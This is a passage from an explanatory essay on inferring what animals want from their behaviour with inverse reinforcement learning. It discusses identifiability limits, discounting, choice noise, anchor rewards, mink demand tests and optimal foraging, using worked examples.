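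A helper might want to work out what would be best for the rat if it were patient, with γ = 0.9, say. Skalse and Abate proved that the rat's behavior generally doesn't determine this, even for an observer who knows exactly how the rat discounts. Their result covers softmax versions of these planners in tasks that always end. Unless the patient rat would give the next step the same weight as the real one does, in nearly every environment, each reward function that fits the behavior has an alternative that fits equally well but makes a different course of action best for the patient rat.

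For example, suppose that a rat starts its run at the fork and gets a bonus of 1 for entering the right arm, then a penalty of 4 on its next step, whatever it does there. For the impatient rat, with k = 3, the next step has a weight of ¼, so the bonus and penalty cancel out. For the patient rat, with γ = 0.9, the penalty would count for 3.6, so the right arm would be worth −0.63 instead of 1.97, and the rat would go left instead of right. We therefore can't tell from the impatient rat's choices whether the bonus and penalty are there.

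### The wait after the reward

Some apparent impatience may be a mistake about time. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes an experiment in which Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013) gave monkeys a choice between a small reward soon and a large one later. In the standard version, the delay before the reward and the pause after it always added up to six seconds. Choosing the large reward therefore took no extra time overall, and a monkey that wanted as much reward as possible per minute should always have chosen it. Namboodiri and colleagues report that animals in experiments with trials of constant length often don't do this.

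Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden fitted a model in which the monkeys tried to maximize reward per second but might misjudge the pause. The model fitted best when it assumed that the monkeys underestimated the pause, which averaged three seconds. They found the same thing in a version where the pause was equally long after either reward and could last up to ten seconds.

If w is how long the animal thinks the pause will be, it compares the options by

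amount / (w + delay) = (1/w) × amount / (1 + delay/w)

The factor 1/w is the same for both options, so the animal chooses exactly like a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1/w. The rat with k = 3 could therefore want as many pellets per step as possible and believe that its next run will start a third of a step after it eats. If the real pause is ten steps, going left gets it 1/11, or 0.09 pellets per step, while going right would get it 3/14, or 0.21. This rat loses more than half its possible food because its belief is false. A helper should teach it how long the pause is, but a rat that already knows this and prefers to eat sooner may be better off left alone.

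*Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* suggests why animals might underestimate the pause. In its model, precision takes effort, so an animal times an interval more carefully when it has more control over the outcome. It has little control during the pause, when it has eaten and is waiting for the next trial.

But the monkeys' choices show a false belief only if we assume they were trying to maximize reward per second. A monkey that knew the length of the pause and discounted with k = 1/w would have chosen the same way. To decide between the two explanations, we need other evidence about how monkeys treat time.

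In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* (Blanchard and Hayden, 2015), four monkeys alternated between the standard choice task and a computer task in which they decided when to leave a patch of food. They were more patient when foraging. Equations for optimal foraging with no adjustable parameters accurately predicted when they left a patch, while the k from the choice task predicted it poorly. Day-to-day changes in a monkey's patience in one task also weren't correlated with changes in the other. These results are hard to explain if k measures a general dislike of waiting.

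The case for a real preference for early rewards is stronger for the rats in Kane et al. (2019), *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, than for Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys. The rats were similarly impatient in both kinds of task, and a single model with separate terms for short-term and long-term rewards fitted each rat's choices in both. The rats also took account of how long they would have to wait for later decisions, which counts against the explanation that they simply failed to notice pauses.

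### How wrong the planner can be

Nobody knows an animal's planner exactly, so it helps to know which mistakes about it are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024) worked this out for several common planners in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The table gives their results for an observer who assumes softmax choice over perfectly planned values. The inferred reward function may identify only the best policy, or it may rank all policies correctly.

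| How the animal really differs | Best policy correct? | Full ranking correct? |
|---|---|---|
| its β is higher or lower, but the same in every state | yes | yes |
| it chooses the best action most often, but its errors follow another pattern | yes | not guaranteed |
| it has a different γ | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| it expects its actions to have different consequences | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

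The second row is encouraging, because an animal need not follow the softmax formula closely. But it doesn't cover the rat that looks three steps ahead, which usually goes the wrong way at the fork. An observer who assumes perfect planning without noise has even less room for error, since Skalse and Abate found no kind of mistake that is guaranteed to be harmless under that assumption.

Even a tiny error in γ can make the inferred rewards very wrong. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.9 pellets for entering an arm cancels a penalty of 1 on the next step, and a bonus of 900 cancels a penalty of 1,000. If we then use γ = 0.89, the small pair leaves a net bonus of 0.01 pellets, but the large pair leaves 10, which is more than all the food in the maze. Skalse and Abate use a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how much two reward functions disagree. They proved that, after any change in γ, some of the reward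 functions that fit the behavior disagree by the full 1.

The same thing happens when the observer is wrong about what the animal expects. Skalse and Abate let a reward depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself. Suppose the right arm contains food half the time, and a rat gets an extra 10 for finding food there and loses 10 for finding none. These rewards average to zero. But if the rat thinks the arm contains food 60 percent of the time, it expects to gain 2 on average, and it will rush to the right for reasons the observer can't see. An observer could make this mistake with the monkeys that misjudged the pause, since most models would assume that they knew how long a trial lasted.

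These are worst cases. No biologist would propose a hidden bonus of 900 pellets, and a method weighted toward small or smooth rewards wouldn't infer one. This may be why Ke and colleagues' estimates hardly changed when they tried a lower γ. But favoring small rewards is also a structural assumption, and the theorem remains a practical problem unless the observer makes it.

### Strong desires and precise choices

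We can often learn what an animal wants without knowing β, but not how much it wants it. Under softmax choice, an animal that chooses *a* over *b* 73 percent of the time has

β × [v(a) − v(b)] = log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

The difference in value could be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1, so an animal that cares a lot but chooses noisily can behave exactly like one that cares less but chooses more consistently.

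In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) studied this problem for two competing players. They show that multiplying all the rewards and the "temperature" (1/β) by the same number leaves the players' behavior unchanged. More data therefore can't determine the overall size of the rewards, so they fix it in advance. If this size is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated temperature is too, but the rewards still have the right proportions to one another. In simulations with assumed sizes from one tenth to ten times the true size, the error in these proportions stayed small.

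For a single animal, that may be enough. If a hen chooses a dust bath over a bare floor 73 percent of the time, and food over a bare floor 88 percent of the time, the difference in value between food and the bare floor is about twice the difference between the dust bath and the bare floor, as long as β was the same in both tests.

Comparisons between species are much harder. Suppose a pig and a hen each choose straw over a bare floor 73 percent of the time. The pig might care ten times as much about straw as the hen does, or a tenth as much, depending on how precisely each animal chooses. A species that had trouble learning which door led to the straw would seem to care less about straw than it really does. That error would be serious if someone used the results to decide which animals should get the straw.

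Fixing the size of each animal's reward function doesn't make the strength of their concerns comparable. In Virk and colleagues' method, the squares of the reward parameters must add up to a constant, such as 1. If a hen cared about only one thing and a pig cared equally about four, the hen's concern would get a value of 1 and each of the pig's would get 0.5. We would conclude that the hen's concern was twice as strong as any of the pig's, only because the pig had more of them. Treating the two animals' totals as equal is a normative assumption, since no choice by either animal could disprove it.

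Hayden (2016), in *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, warns that a resemblance researchers use to justify comparing patience between species may be a coincidence.

### Rats that choose the wrong port

Even comparisons within one animal depend on β staying the same, and there is good evidence that it doesn't. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) trained rats to judge whether a series of clicks, flashes or both came faster or slower than 12.5 per second. The rats earned a drop of water by going to the right-hand port for fast series and the left-hand port for slow ones. They sometimes made mistakes even when the answer was obvious. Researchers call these mistakes lapses and usually attribute them to inattention or clumsy movement.

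Across 17 rats and almost 350,000 trials, the lapse rates for fast and slow series added up to 21 percent with clicks alone, 17 percent with flashes alone and 6 percent with both. Clumsiness should have affected all three conditions equally. Inattention was a better explanation, because a rat might notice two signals more easily than one. To test this, the researchers combined informative clicks with flashes at 12 per second, which was too close to the boundary between fast and slow to help. These trials were just as noticeable as the others with both signals, but the rats lapsed more often on them.

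Pisupati and colleagues propose that the rats were exploring. A rat that isn't sure what each choice is worth can learn more by occasionally trying the one that looks worse, so in their model β is lower when the rat is less certain. To test this, they changed the reward at the right port. When they increased the drop from 24 to 36 microliters, rats lapsed less often on fast series, and when they reduced it to 16, rats lapsed more often. Lapses on slow series didn't change either time. Clumsiness should have changed neither kind of lapse, and inattention should have changed both, because inattentive rats wouldn't have known which kind of series they had missed.

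The researchers then rewarded half of the wrong choices on fast series, and the rats again lapsed more often on those series. In some trials mixed in with these, a light showed which port had water. Rats made mistakes on only about 1 percent of the light trials, regardless of the size of the drop.

Only three rats took part in each test with a different drop size, and there are other explanations for lapses. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* argues that earlier trials can bias how an animal builds up evidence on the next one, which would look like a lapse. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* supports exploration with results from two monkeys, which tended to lapse more in sessions in which they learned more from the outcomes of their choices (r = 0.49 over 89 sessions). If the lapses had come from tiredness or distraction,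 the monkeys should have learned less in those sessions.

A changing β can greatly distort estimates of value. Assuming lapses were equally common on fast and slow series, rats made mistakes on 10.5 percent of the easiest trials with clicks alone and on 3 percent of those with both signals. Under softmax choice, the value of the water multiplied by β was log(0.895/0.105), or 2.14, in the first case and log(0.97/0.03), or 3.48, in the second. The drop of water was the same in both cases, but an observer who assumed a constant β would conclude that it was worth 62 percent more to a rat that had both heard and seen the signal.

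β varied from one state to another, so this isn't one of the harmless mistakes about β that Skalse and Abate describe. We can still identify the best action, since the rats usually chose the correct port, but we can't trust the estimated sizes of the rewards. Models of mice in the labyrinth have the same weakness if they assume one level of noise for the whole maze. A mouse may choose more randomly in parts it doesn't know well, and the model would then underestimate how much the mouse cares about what is there.

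If the lapses are exploration, we still don't know whether the rat values exploring. It may want only water, and give some up now because it falsely believes the rules could change. Or it may like finding things out. A helper who closed the wrong port on every trial would get more water for a rat that wants only water, without taking away anything it values, but would deprive a rat that likes finding things out of the chance to explore.

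### Cautious mice

Caution is another trait that could belong to either the planner or the reward function. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with artificial learning agents. The thirsty mice crossed an arena full of obstacles to get water, while a robot chased them and blasted them with air if it caught them. The agents did the same in a simulation, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a blast of air.

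Mice reached the water without being caught in 86 percent of runs and agents in about 80 percent. The agents ran almost straight to the goal and visited only 21 percent of the arena, while the mice visited 77 percent of it, followed the walls in about 70 percent of runs and often waited near the entrance.

An observer who assumed that mice plan like the agents would have to explain this by giving them rewards for walls and doorways. Han and colleagues changed how the agents learned instead. First, they multiplied the penalties in an agent's memories of bad encounters by 200. It explored more widely and stayed closer to the walls, but it still didn't wait at the entrance. They then added a penalty on variance, so that the agent learned from the target

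r + γ [Q(s′, π(s′)) − α Var Q(s′, a)]

Here Q(s′, a) is the value of taking action a in the next state s′ and continuing from there. The variance is over the possible actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The variance rose sharply when the robot appeared or came closer, so the agent learned to be careful about entering such states.

With both changes, the overlap between the places the agent and the mice visited rose from 20.9 to 86.1 percent. The agent waited at the start of 32 percent of its runs, compared with 28 percent for the mice and none for the original agent. Its runs lasted 13.9 steps on average, almost the same as the mice's 14.0 and about twice the original agent's 7.1. However, the overlap doesn't measure how often each place was visited, and the mice still kept closer to the walls than the agent did.

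Han and colleagues describe the first change as a kind of traumatic memory, which would make it part of the planner. But an agent with an ordinary memory would learn the same thing if the penalty for an air blast were 200 instead of 1. They had made the reward and the penalty equal because they considered both water and air blasts mild. A mouse that found the blasts terrifying could be very cautious even if it learned normally.

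We can move the variance penalty into the reward function too:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − γα × (expected variance in the next state)

An agent with this reward and no variance penalty in its planner would have the same values and could follow the same policy. The two accounts might imply different behavior in a new arena, where a mouse that disliked particular places would keep avoiding them, while a mouse with a cautious planner would reassess the dangers. But a mouse could also dislike a kind of situation wherever it occurred, and then the two accounts would imply the same behavior in every arena.

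Han and colleagues interpret the variance in value across actions as uncertainty, but it measures how much the choice of the next action matters. If an agent knows that turning left is worth 1 and turning right is worth −1, the variance is 1, even though the agent has no doubt about what to do. Penalizing this variance makes agents act more like mice, but that doesn't show that mice are avoiding uncertainty.

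Suppose a mouse stands at the entrance, and that entering is worth 0.6 and waiting 0.3 if we count only water and air blasts. If the variance in the next state is 1, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the penalty is 0.45. Entering is then worth only 0.15, so the mouse waits. If the penalty is part of the planner, the mouse loses 0.3 by waiting, and nudging it through the door would help it. If the penalty is part of what the mouse values, waiting is the right choice, and the nudge would leave it 0.15 worse off.

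## Changing the environment and using rewards thought to be known

A mouse that waits at the entrance to an arena may plan cautiously, or it may dislike danger, and we can't determine which from more recordings in the same arena. An experimenter could change the arena and watch how the mouse adapts, or study the mouse in a task where its reward seems obvious, such as water for a thirsty mouse. The experimenter could learn how the mouse plans in that task, then use this to interpret what it does in the arena.

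### Counting the unknowns

In a small task with 10 states and 3 actions, the animal's policy consists of three probabilities for each state. These add up to 1, so two of them fix the third, and the whole policy gives an observer 20 free numbers. The reward function has 30 numbers, one for each action in each state. For each of these 30 combinations, the animal's beliefs about which of the 10 states will follow take 9 numbers, or 270 in all. With the discount factor, that makes 301 unknowns, even if we assume that the animal follows softmax choice with a known β.

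Rawat and Rust use this kind of count to explain why economists need extra assumptions to infer preferences. The table shows how the balance changes in the small task.

| What the observer assumes | Unknowns | Numbers observed |
|---|---|---|
| softmax choice with a known β | 301 | 20 |
| the same, and the animal knows what its actions lead to | 31 | 20 |
| the same, and γ is known | 30 | 20 |
| the same, and one action in each state has a known reward | 20 | 20 |
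| no known rewards, but a second environment that the animal also knows | 30 | 40 |
| a second environment, with the animal's beliefs unknown in both | 570 | 40 |

Nearly all of the reduction comes from assuming that the animal knows what its actions lead to. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. Without it, each new environment gives the observer 20 more numbers but adds 270 unknowns.

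### What a second environment adds

Counting only suggests what is possible, because some of the observed numbers may repeat the same information. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) supplied the proofs for softmax choice in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the observer knows the policy, β, γ and the consequences of every action. Even then, behavior in a single environment does not determine the state-dependent shift in rewards that Magnac and Thesmar found, which leaves ten free numbers in the small task. The shift remains because an animal chooses an action for both its immediate reward and where it leads, and its choices reveal only the total.

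A second environment can separate the two. Imagine a rat in a box with two levers. In the first box, lever A opens chamber X and lever B opens chamber Y, and the rat presses A 88 percent of the time. In the second box the experimenter has swapped the connections, so that A opens Y and B opens X, and the rat presses A 62 percent of the time. Let Δr be how much more the rat likes pressing A than pressing B, and Δv how much more it values being in X than in Y. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9,

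Δr + 0.9Δv = log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 1.99

Δr − 0.9Δv = log(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49

so Δr is about 1.24 and Δv about 0.83. The rat likes the lever and also prefers chamber X.

The two-environment proof that Rawat and Rust report comes from Cao and colleagues and extends this calculation to a whole reward function. Cao and colleagues also warn that small errors can grow when the environments are too alike. Suppose the second box only weakens the connections, so each lever opens its usual chamber 90 percent of the time and the other one 10 percent of the time. The rat would then press A about 86 percent of the time instead of 88. Even with 1,000 presses in each box, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the estimate of Δv would be nearly useless.

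Cao and colleagues also show that one environment can be enough to infer the rewards if the task ends at a set time. On its last move, the animal has nothing left to plan for except whatever follows the task, so its choice reflects the immediate reward. Comparing that choice with earlier ones reveals the remaining rewards. This works only if the animal knows when the task will end and its actions can take it to enough different places.

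Amin and Singh assume an agent that always takes the best action, and their method chooses environments in two stages. In the first, the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other place, which shows which of the two it prefers. A knockout tournament of these choices finds the best and worst places. In the second, the agent can either stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best place or the worst one. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where its current place falls on a scale from worst to best. For a maze with 100 places, the method would need about 7 environments to find the best place, 7 to find the worst, and 7 more to put every other place on that scale to within one percent.

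The animal would have to learn from scratch where every action led in each of the twenty-one environments. The gambles also work only if the animal weighs probabilities correctly. The mice that Rivalan and colleagues tested responded more strongly to differences in probability than to differences in the size of a drop. If a mouse treated a 60 percent chance of the best place as if it were 50 percent, a place halfway up the scale would get a score of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

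Amin and Singh thought it unrealistic to assume that an experimenter could build every possible environment, so they also considered one who can only add walls to a maze. They simulated agents on a grid of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They first tried to recover these rewards from behavior in a single maze, repeating the attempt with many different mazes and settings. Even the best attempt misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

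### Anchor actions

Economists often have data from only one environment, so many of them assume they know the reward of one action, called an anchor action, in every state. In the small task, this assumption supplies the ten missing numbers. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialized fiction in which the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero.

For an animal, the obvious reward to treat as known is the reward for resting. Suppose an observer assumes that resting is worth nothing anywhere, but a mouse actually gets 0.1 from each step of rest in its nest and nothing from resting in the open. With γ = 0.9, resting in the nest forever is worth 1 to the mouse. The observer has ruled this out, so they need another reason for the mouse to go home. The only reward function that fits gives the mouse 0.9 for entering the nest and takes away 1 for leaving it.

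This reward function reproduces every choice the mouse makes in that environment. But suppose a keeper is deciding whether to lift the mouse into its nest and let it stay there. The estimate implies that the mouse would gain nothing, because it never walked in, but under its real reward function it would gain 1. Rawat and Rust warn that assuming an anchor is "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor still fits the policy perfectly, and only its predictions for new conditions are wrong.

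People who study animals could at least try several anchor rewards and see which conclusions change. In the example, they would conclude that the mouse prefers going home whichever anchor they used, but their conclusion about whether it enjoys being there would change.

### What the animal knows

The two-lever calculation assumed that the rat knew about the swap. If it hasn't noticed, it presses A 88 percent of the time in both boxes. An observer who thinks it has noticed will get Δr = 1.99 and Δv = 0, and conclude that the rat strongly prefers lever A and doesn't care which chamber it ends up in. If the rat has half learned the swap, and expects either lever to open either chamber with equal probability, it will press A 78 percent of the time after the swap. The observer will then estimate its preference for chamber X at half its true size.

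*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this problem can persist even when the observer knows what an agent wants and the agent fully understands its present environment. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each one affects its patients' disease and blood pressure. Someone then uses it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two models of what causes the disease fit everything the system has learned, but they favor different treatments for these patients. An observer can't tell which model the system has, so they can't predict its choice.

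A rat in a new maze is in a similar position until it has explored. If it makes an unexpected choice, its values or its expectations about the maze may differ from what the observer thought. The proofs by Amin and Singh and by Cao and colleagues allow only for a difference in values.

An animal trained only briefly in a new environment may have false beliefs about it, so the usual remedy is to train the animal until it knows the new environment as well as the old one. But training can change the planner, as when over-trained rats stop heading for a place and simply repeat a turn. It can also change the reward function, which both proofs require to stay the same across environments. The starlings that Schuck-Paim and colleagues trained got more food in one treatment than in another, and this was enough to shift their preferences.

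As a control, the experimenter can return the rat to the first box after the second. If it again presses A 88 percent of the time, its values and planner have probably not changed much. If it presses A 75 percent of the time, something has changed, but the control doesn't show what.

### The negated pair in every environment

All of these results assume a specific planner, either perfect planning or softmax choice with a known β. Without an assumption of this kind, testing the rat in new environments can't even show whether it likes or hates chamber X.

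The negated pair reverses both the planner and the reward, and the two reversals cancel out in every environment. In the lever example, the negated rat has Δr = −1.24 and Δv = −0.83, so it dislikes lever A and chamber X. It chooses what it likes less as consistently as the ordinary rat chooses what it likes more. Like the ordinary rat, it presses A 88 percent of the time in the first box and 62 percent in the second, and the two will also match in any third box.

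Amin and Singh run into a milder version of the problem. An agent that values every state equally can do anything without making a mistake, so no series of experiments can rule out such indifference. They therefore require their method to work only for agents that prefer some states to others. This assumption is easy to accept for a mouse but harder for a worm that may be steering by reflex, because whether the worm prefers anything is part of what we want to know.

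### Mink that pay to swim

Welfare scientists often change just one feature of the environment, how hard an animal must work for something it might want, for example by requiring more lever presses or making a door heavier to push through. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* calls the good a necessity if the extra work hardly affects how much the animal consumes, and a luxury if consumption drops sharply.

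Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested 16 mink from farm stock. Each lived alone in an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven extra compartments. One held a pool about 1.5 meters long and 20 centimeters deep. Others held a second nest, a raised platform, a tunnel, toys, or objects such as traffic cones that changed every day. The last was empty, to check whether the mink just wanted more room. The researchers raised the weight on the doors from zero to 1.25 kilograms, keeping each weight in place for a week.

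The pool came first on all four measures that Mason and colleagues used. The mink spent the most total effort on it, were willing to work hardest for a single visit, and reduced their visits to it least as the required effort rose. It also had the largest consumer surplus, which is the area under a graph of demand against required effort.

This ranking doesn't depend much on how mink plan. A given weight should take a mink about the same effort to push at any door, so the observer doesn't have to know how unpleasant pushing is. A mink whose choices were partly random would still tend to push the heaviest weights for what it valued most. The empty compartment makes it unlikely that the mink went to the pool only for extra space.

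It is harder to say how much more they valued it. A mink makes its effort at the door and gets its reward later, so the most effort it will make also depends on its patience. Suppose that a swim gives a mink a reward of 10 at once, while a hay nest gives it 1 a minute for half an hour. For a mink with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per minute, the nest is worth 9.6 at the door, almost as much as the swim. For a second mink with γ = 0.8, the nest is worth only 5.0, so it would make half as much effort for the nest as for the swim, although it enjoys each minute in the hay as much as the first mink does.

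The choice of measure matters too. If a mink has to do twice as much work to reach a pool, and it halves its visits but stays twice as long each time, its number of visits suggests that the pool is a luxury, while its total time in the water suggests a necessity. *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals* recommends measuring the "maximum price", the most work an animal will do for access, because animals can change how often they visit and how long they stay. *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, a later study of mice, instead fixes the reward at ten seconds of drinking, after which the mouse must leave the corner and come back before it can earn more. The number of nose pokes required rises every day, while a second corner always offers another liquid for one poke. Because the mouse can always drink there, the point at which it stops working for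 apple juice shows how much more it wants juice than plain water, rather than how thirsty it is.

None of these improvements rules out the negated pair. A mink that hated swimming, enjoyed pushing heavy doors and always did what it liked least would enter the pool at exactly the same door weights as a rational mink with the opposite preferences. Mason and colleagues exclude this possibility with a sensible assumption that no choice of door weight could test. In *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, they write that feelings motivate behavior in humans and that, if other animals are similar, "measuring what they prefer will reveal what gives them pleasure".

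A farmed mink might also enter the pool because it falsely expects to find prey there, as wild mink do when they dive. If so, its effort to reach the pool measures how much it values the prey it expects. After weeks of using a pool without prey, a mink should have stopped expecting any, unless evolution has built the search into its planner. An experimenter could put food in the pool for some mink and never for others, and see whether the second group gradually stopped working to reach it. If they kept working, a false expectation would be less likely, though a fixed urge to search could still explain their behavior.

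Trying the pool may also have changed what the mink wanted. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, the mink had never encountered open water before, and each had two days of free access to all the compartments before the test. They may have valued swimming all along and only needed to discover it, in which case every mink in a farm cage is missing something it values. Or the experience may have created the desire, and a mink that has never swum loses nothing. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because a mink has to try the pool before the test can measure how much it wants to swim.

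Besides observing the mink's choices, Mason and colleagues measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. It rose by 34 percent when they blocked the pool for a day and by 50 percent when they withheld food, but it didn't rise when they blocked the second nest or the empty compartment. However, the mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool also became the most active, so part of the increase may come from exercise.

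### Learning the planner from a known reward

If we know what an animal wants in one task, we can use its behavior there to measure its planner. Rawat and Rust describe a similar approach in professional tennis. Economists assumed that servers want to win the game, then used the direction of each serve to infer what the players believed about their chances.

Water seems an equally safe guess for something a thirsty mouse values. Let a drop of water be worth 1 and an empty arm 0, and suppose the mouse chooses an arm with a drop over an empty arm 90 percent of the time. Under softmax choice, its β is log 9, or about 2.2. Suppose we then replace the water with a running wheel, and the mouse chooses the wheel over the empty arm 75 percent of the time. If its β is still 2.2, the wheel is worth log 3 / 2.2, or about half a drop.

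Assuming that a mouse likes water also fixes the sign of its other rewards in every task where it uses the same planner. If the mouse likes water and goes to it, its planner must seek what the mouse likes. If it uses the same planner when it runs to the wheel, it must like the wheel too. This rules out the negated pair, in which the mouse dislikes both and its planner seeks what it dislikes. That pair produces the same behavior, so no number of new mazes could rule it out, and the assumption that the mouse likes water is still normative.

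Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn planners this way for simulated agents with biases such as shortsightedness. In one method, they trained a neural network on many known reward functions and the resulting policies until it could predict the policy from the reward. To infer the reward behind a new policy, they adjusted a trial reward until the network predicted that policy.

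Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could give better estimates than assuming the wrong one. But their network could only approximate planning, and this reduced accuracy far more than learning the biases improved it. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

*Supervised Reward Inference* avoids that drawback by training a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, without learning a planner. On Shah and colleagues' test problems, it did at least as well as their planner-learning method with every kind of biased agent and came close to the best possible score. It also worked for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and place an object. The network's input consisted only of gestures in which the arm reached toward the goal without picking anything up. A robot trained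 on the inferred rewards covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for a robot trained on the true rewards.

Some of the simulated arms consistently reached for the wrong spot, which in the extreme case was the mirror image of the goal. The network handled consistent errors like these much better than heavy random noise. An arm that always does the opposite of what it should is close to a negated planner, and the network can interpret it correctly because the training examples are labeled with the true goals, which we would have to supply for animals.

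### Carrying the planner to another task

*Supervised Reward Inference* includes a proof that, with enough data, its method makes the best possible guess about the reward. The proof assumes that new behavior comes from the same distribution as the training examples. This is a serious restriction for animals, because we most want to learn the values of those whose goals we couldn't label in advance. If a laboratory trained a network on thirsty mice looking for water in different places, the network would infer that a mouse running to a dark corner was looking for water there, because none of its training examples showed a mouse that wanted darkness.

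The amount of data required is also a problem, because no one can look up a mouse's true rewards. The robot experiments usually used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations with known rewards. With only 80 tasks, 100 known rewards per task, and demonstrations that circled the wrong spot, the robot made almost no progress on picking up and placing an object.

An observer who measures only β needs much less data, but has to assume that β stays the same between tasks. Pisupati and colleagues' rats made more mistakes when they were less sure what they had heard or seen. If the mouse with the running wheel is half as precise in the unfamiliar task, with a β of 1.1, then the wheel is worth a full drop of water instead of half a drop. An experimenter could check for this by offering water in the unfamiliar task. If the mouse still chose the drop 90 percent of the time, there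 would be less reason to worry that β had changed.

Even the reward for a thirsty mouse is less certain than it looks. The thirsty mice in Rosenberg and colleagues' labyrinth spent most of their time exploring. Someone who assumed that they wanted only water would have to attribute most of this exploration to their planners, perhaps as very noisy choice (a low β). If that low β were then used for another task, everything the mice chose there would seem more valuable to them than it was. A short test that offered the mouse water and nothing else of interest would be safer, although the planner inferred from it might apply only to tasks that also offer little else of interest.

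### From people to monkeys

People can be told what to aim for, so researchers can test a method on them before using it on animals. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024) used a task in which a cursor drifts away from the center of a screen, faster the further it gets. The subject moves a hand sideways to counter the drift and has to keep the cursor on the screen for six seconds. One way to do this is to keep bringing the cursor back to the center, which Sadeghi and colleagues call position control. Another is to keep the cursor as still as possible wherever it is, which they call velocity control.

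They first simulated a planner that made the best possible corrections given delays, noise and the effort of moving. With position control, the cursor swung back and forth around the center, and with velocity control it drifted slowly. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the two using the typical size of the cursor's displacement and speed. On new simulated trials, it misclassified 6.2 percent of the position control trials and 5.5 percent of the velocity control trials.

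Twelve people then did the task, six instructed to keep the cursor at the center and six to keep it still. The classifier had not been trained on human data, but its average output for each person matched the instructions. Sadeghi and colleagues applied it to data from two monkeys in an earlier experiment only after this test. Monkey I seemed to favor velocity control and Monkey J position control.

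Testing the classifier on people who were told which goal to pursue provides much stronger evidence than a good fit to the monkeys' behavior alone. The people's goals were known independently of their behavior, so the test could have shown that the classifier was wrong, but it didn't. The researchers also varied the simulated delays, noise and penalty for effort, but none of these changes made one goal look like the other. The result should therefore hold even if a monkey's nerves and muscles differ somewhat from a person's.

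But the error rates apply only to subjects that have one of the two goals. The classifier labeled many trials, from both people and monkeys, as uncertain because they fell between the two. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that subjects may have mixed the goals or switched between them, and they don't claim to have found the "ground truth". If a monkey had some third aim, such as moving its hand as little as possible, the classifier might also label its trials uncertain, or it might confidently assign them to one of the two goals. The simulations suggest that starting the cursor at a random distance from the center would separate position control from velocity control more clearly, but this wouldn't reveal a goal that the researchers hadn't thought of.

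It is also unclear whether these goals belong in the monkeys' reward functions. The monkeys earned a reward for keeping the cursor on the screen, and in the simulations both strategies succeeded about equally often. Monkey I may not have cared how fast the cursor moved. The experimenters had asked the people to keep the cursor still, but for the monkeys this may have been only a way of earning the reward. If so, a keeper who slowed the cursor down to please Monkey I would help it only to the extent that the slower cursor earned it more reward.

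## Using evolution to guess what animals want

The researchers who studied the monkeys' balancing task had to think of the possible goals themselves, but biologists often use evolution to guess an animal's goals. Animals left more descendants if they found food, avoided predators and mated, so we would expect living animals to try to do these things and to be fairly good at them. An observer who accepts this can write down much of the reward function before watching the animal, and attribute any behavior that doesn't fit it to the planner.

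Optimal foraging theory, which predicts how animals should search for food, makes this assumption precise. An animal's fitness is its success at leaving descendants. Biologists can rarely count the descendants that result from one choice, so they often use the rate of energy gain as a proxy for fitness, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues explain. *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* lists other proxies, including fertilization rate and the avoidance of starvation.

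The theory's best-known result, the marginal value theorem, concerns an animal that feeds in one patch until food gets scarce and then travels to another. Let F(t) be the energy it gains in a patch in time t, and T the travel time between patches. As *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* sets out, the animal does best if it leaves at the time t* when

F′(t*) = F(t*) / (T + t*)

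A bird should leave a patch when its rate of gain falls to its average rate over the whole cycle, including travel. Suppose that it gains F(t) = 10t / (t + 5) units of energy in t minutes at a patch. It should then leave after 5 minutes if the next patch is 5 minutes away, and after 10 if the next patch is 20 minutes away. If we assume that the bird wants energy, we can predict this without estimating any preference. If it leaves after 3 minutes when the next patch is 5 minutes away, it loses about 6 percent of its possible intake, and we can call that a mistake.

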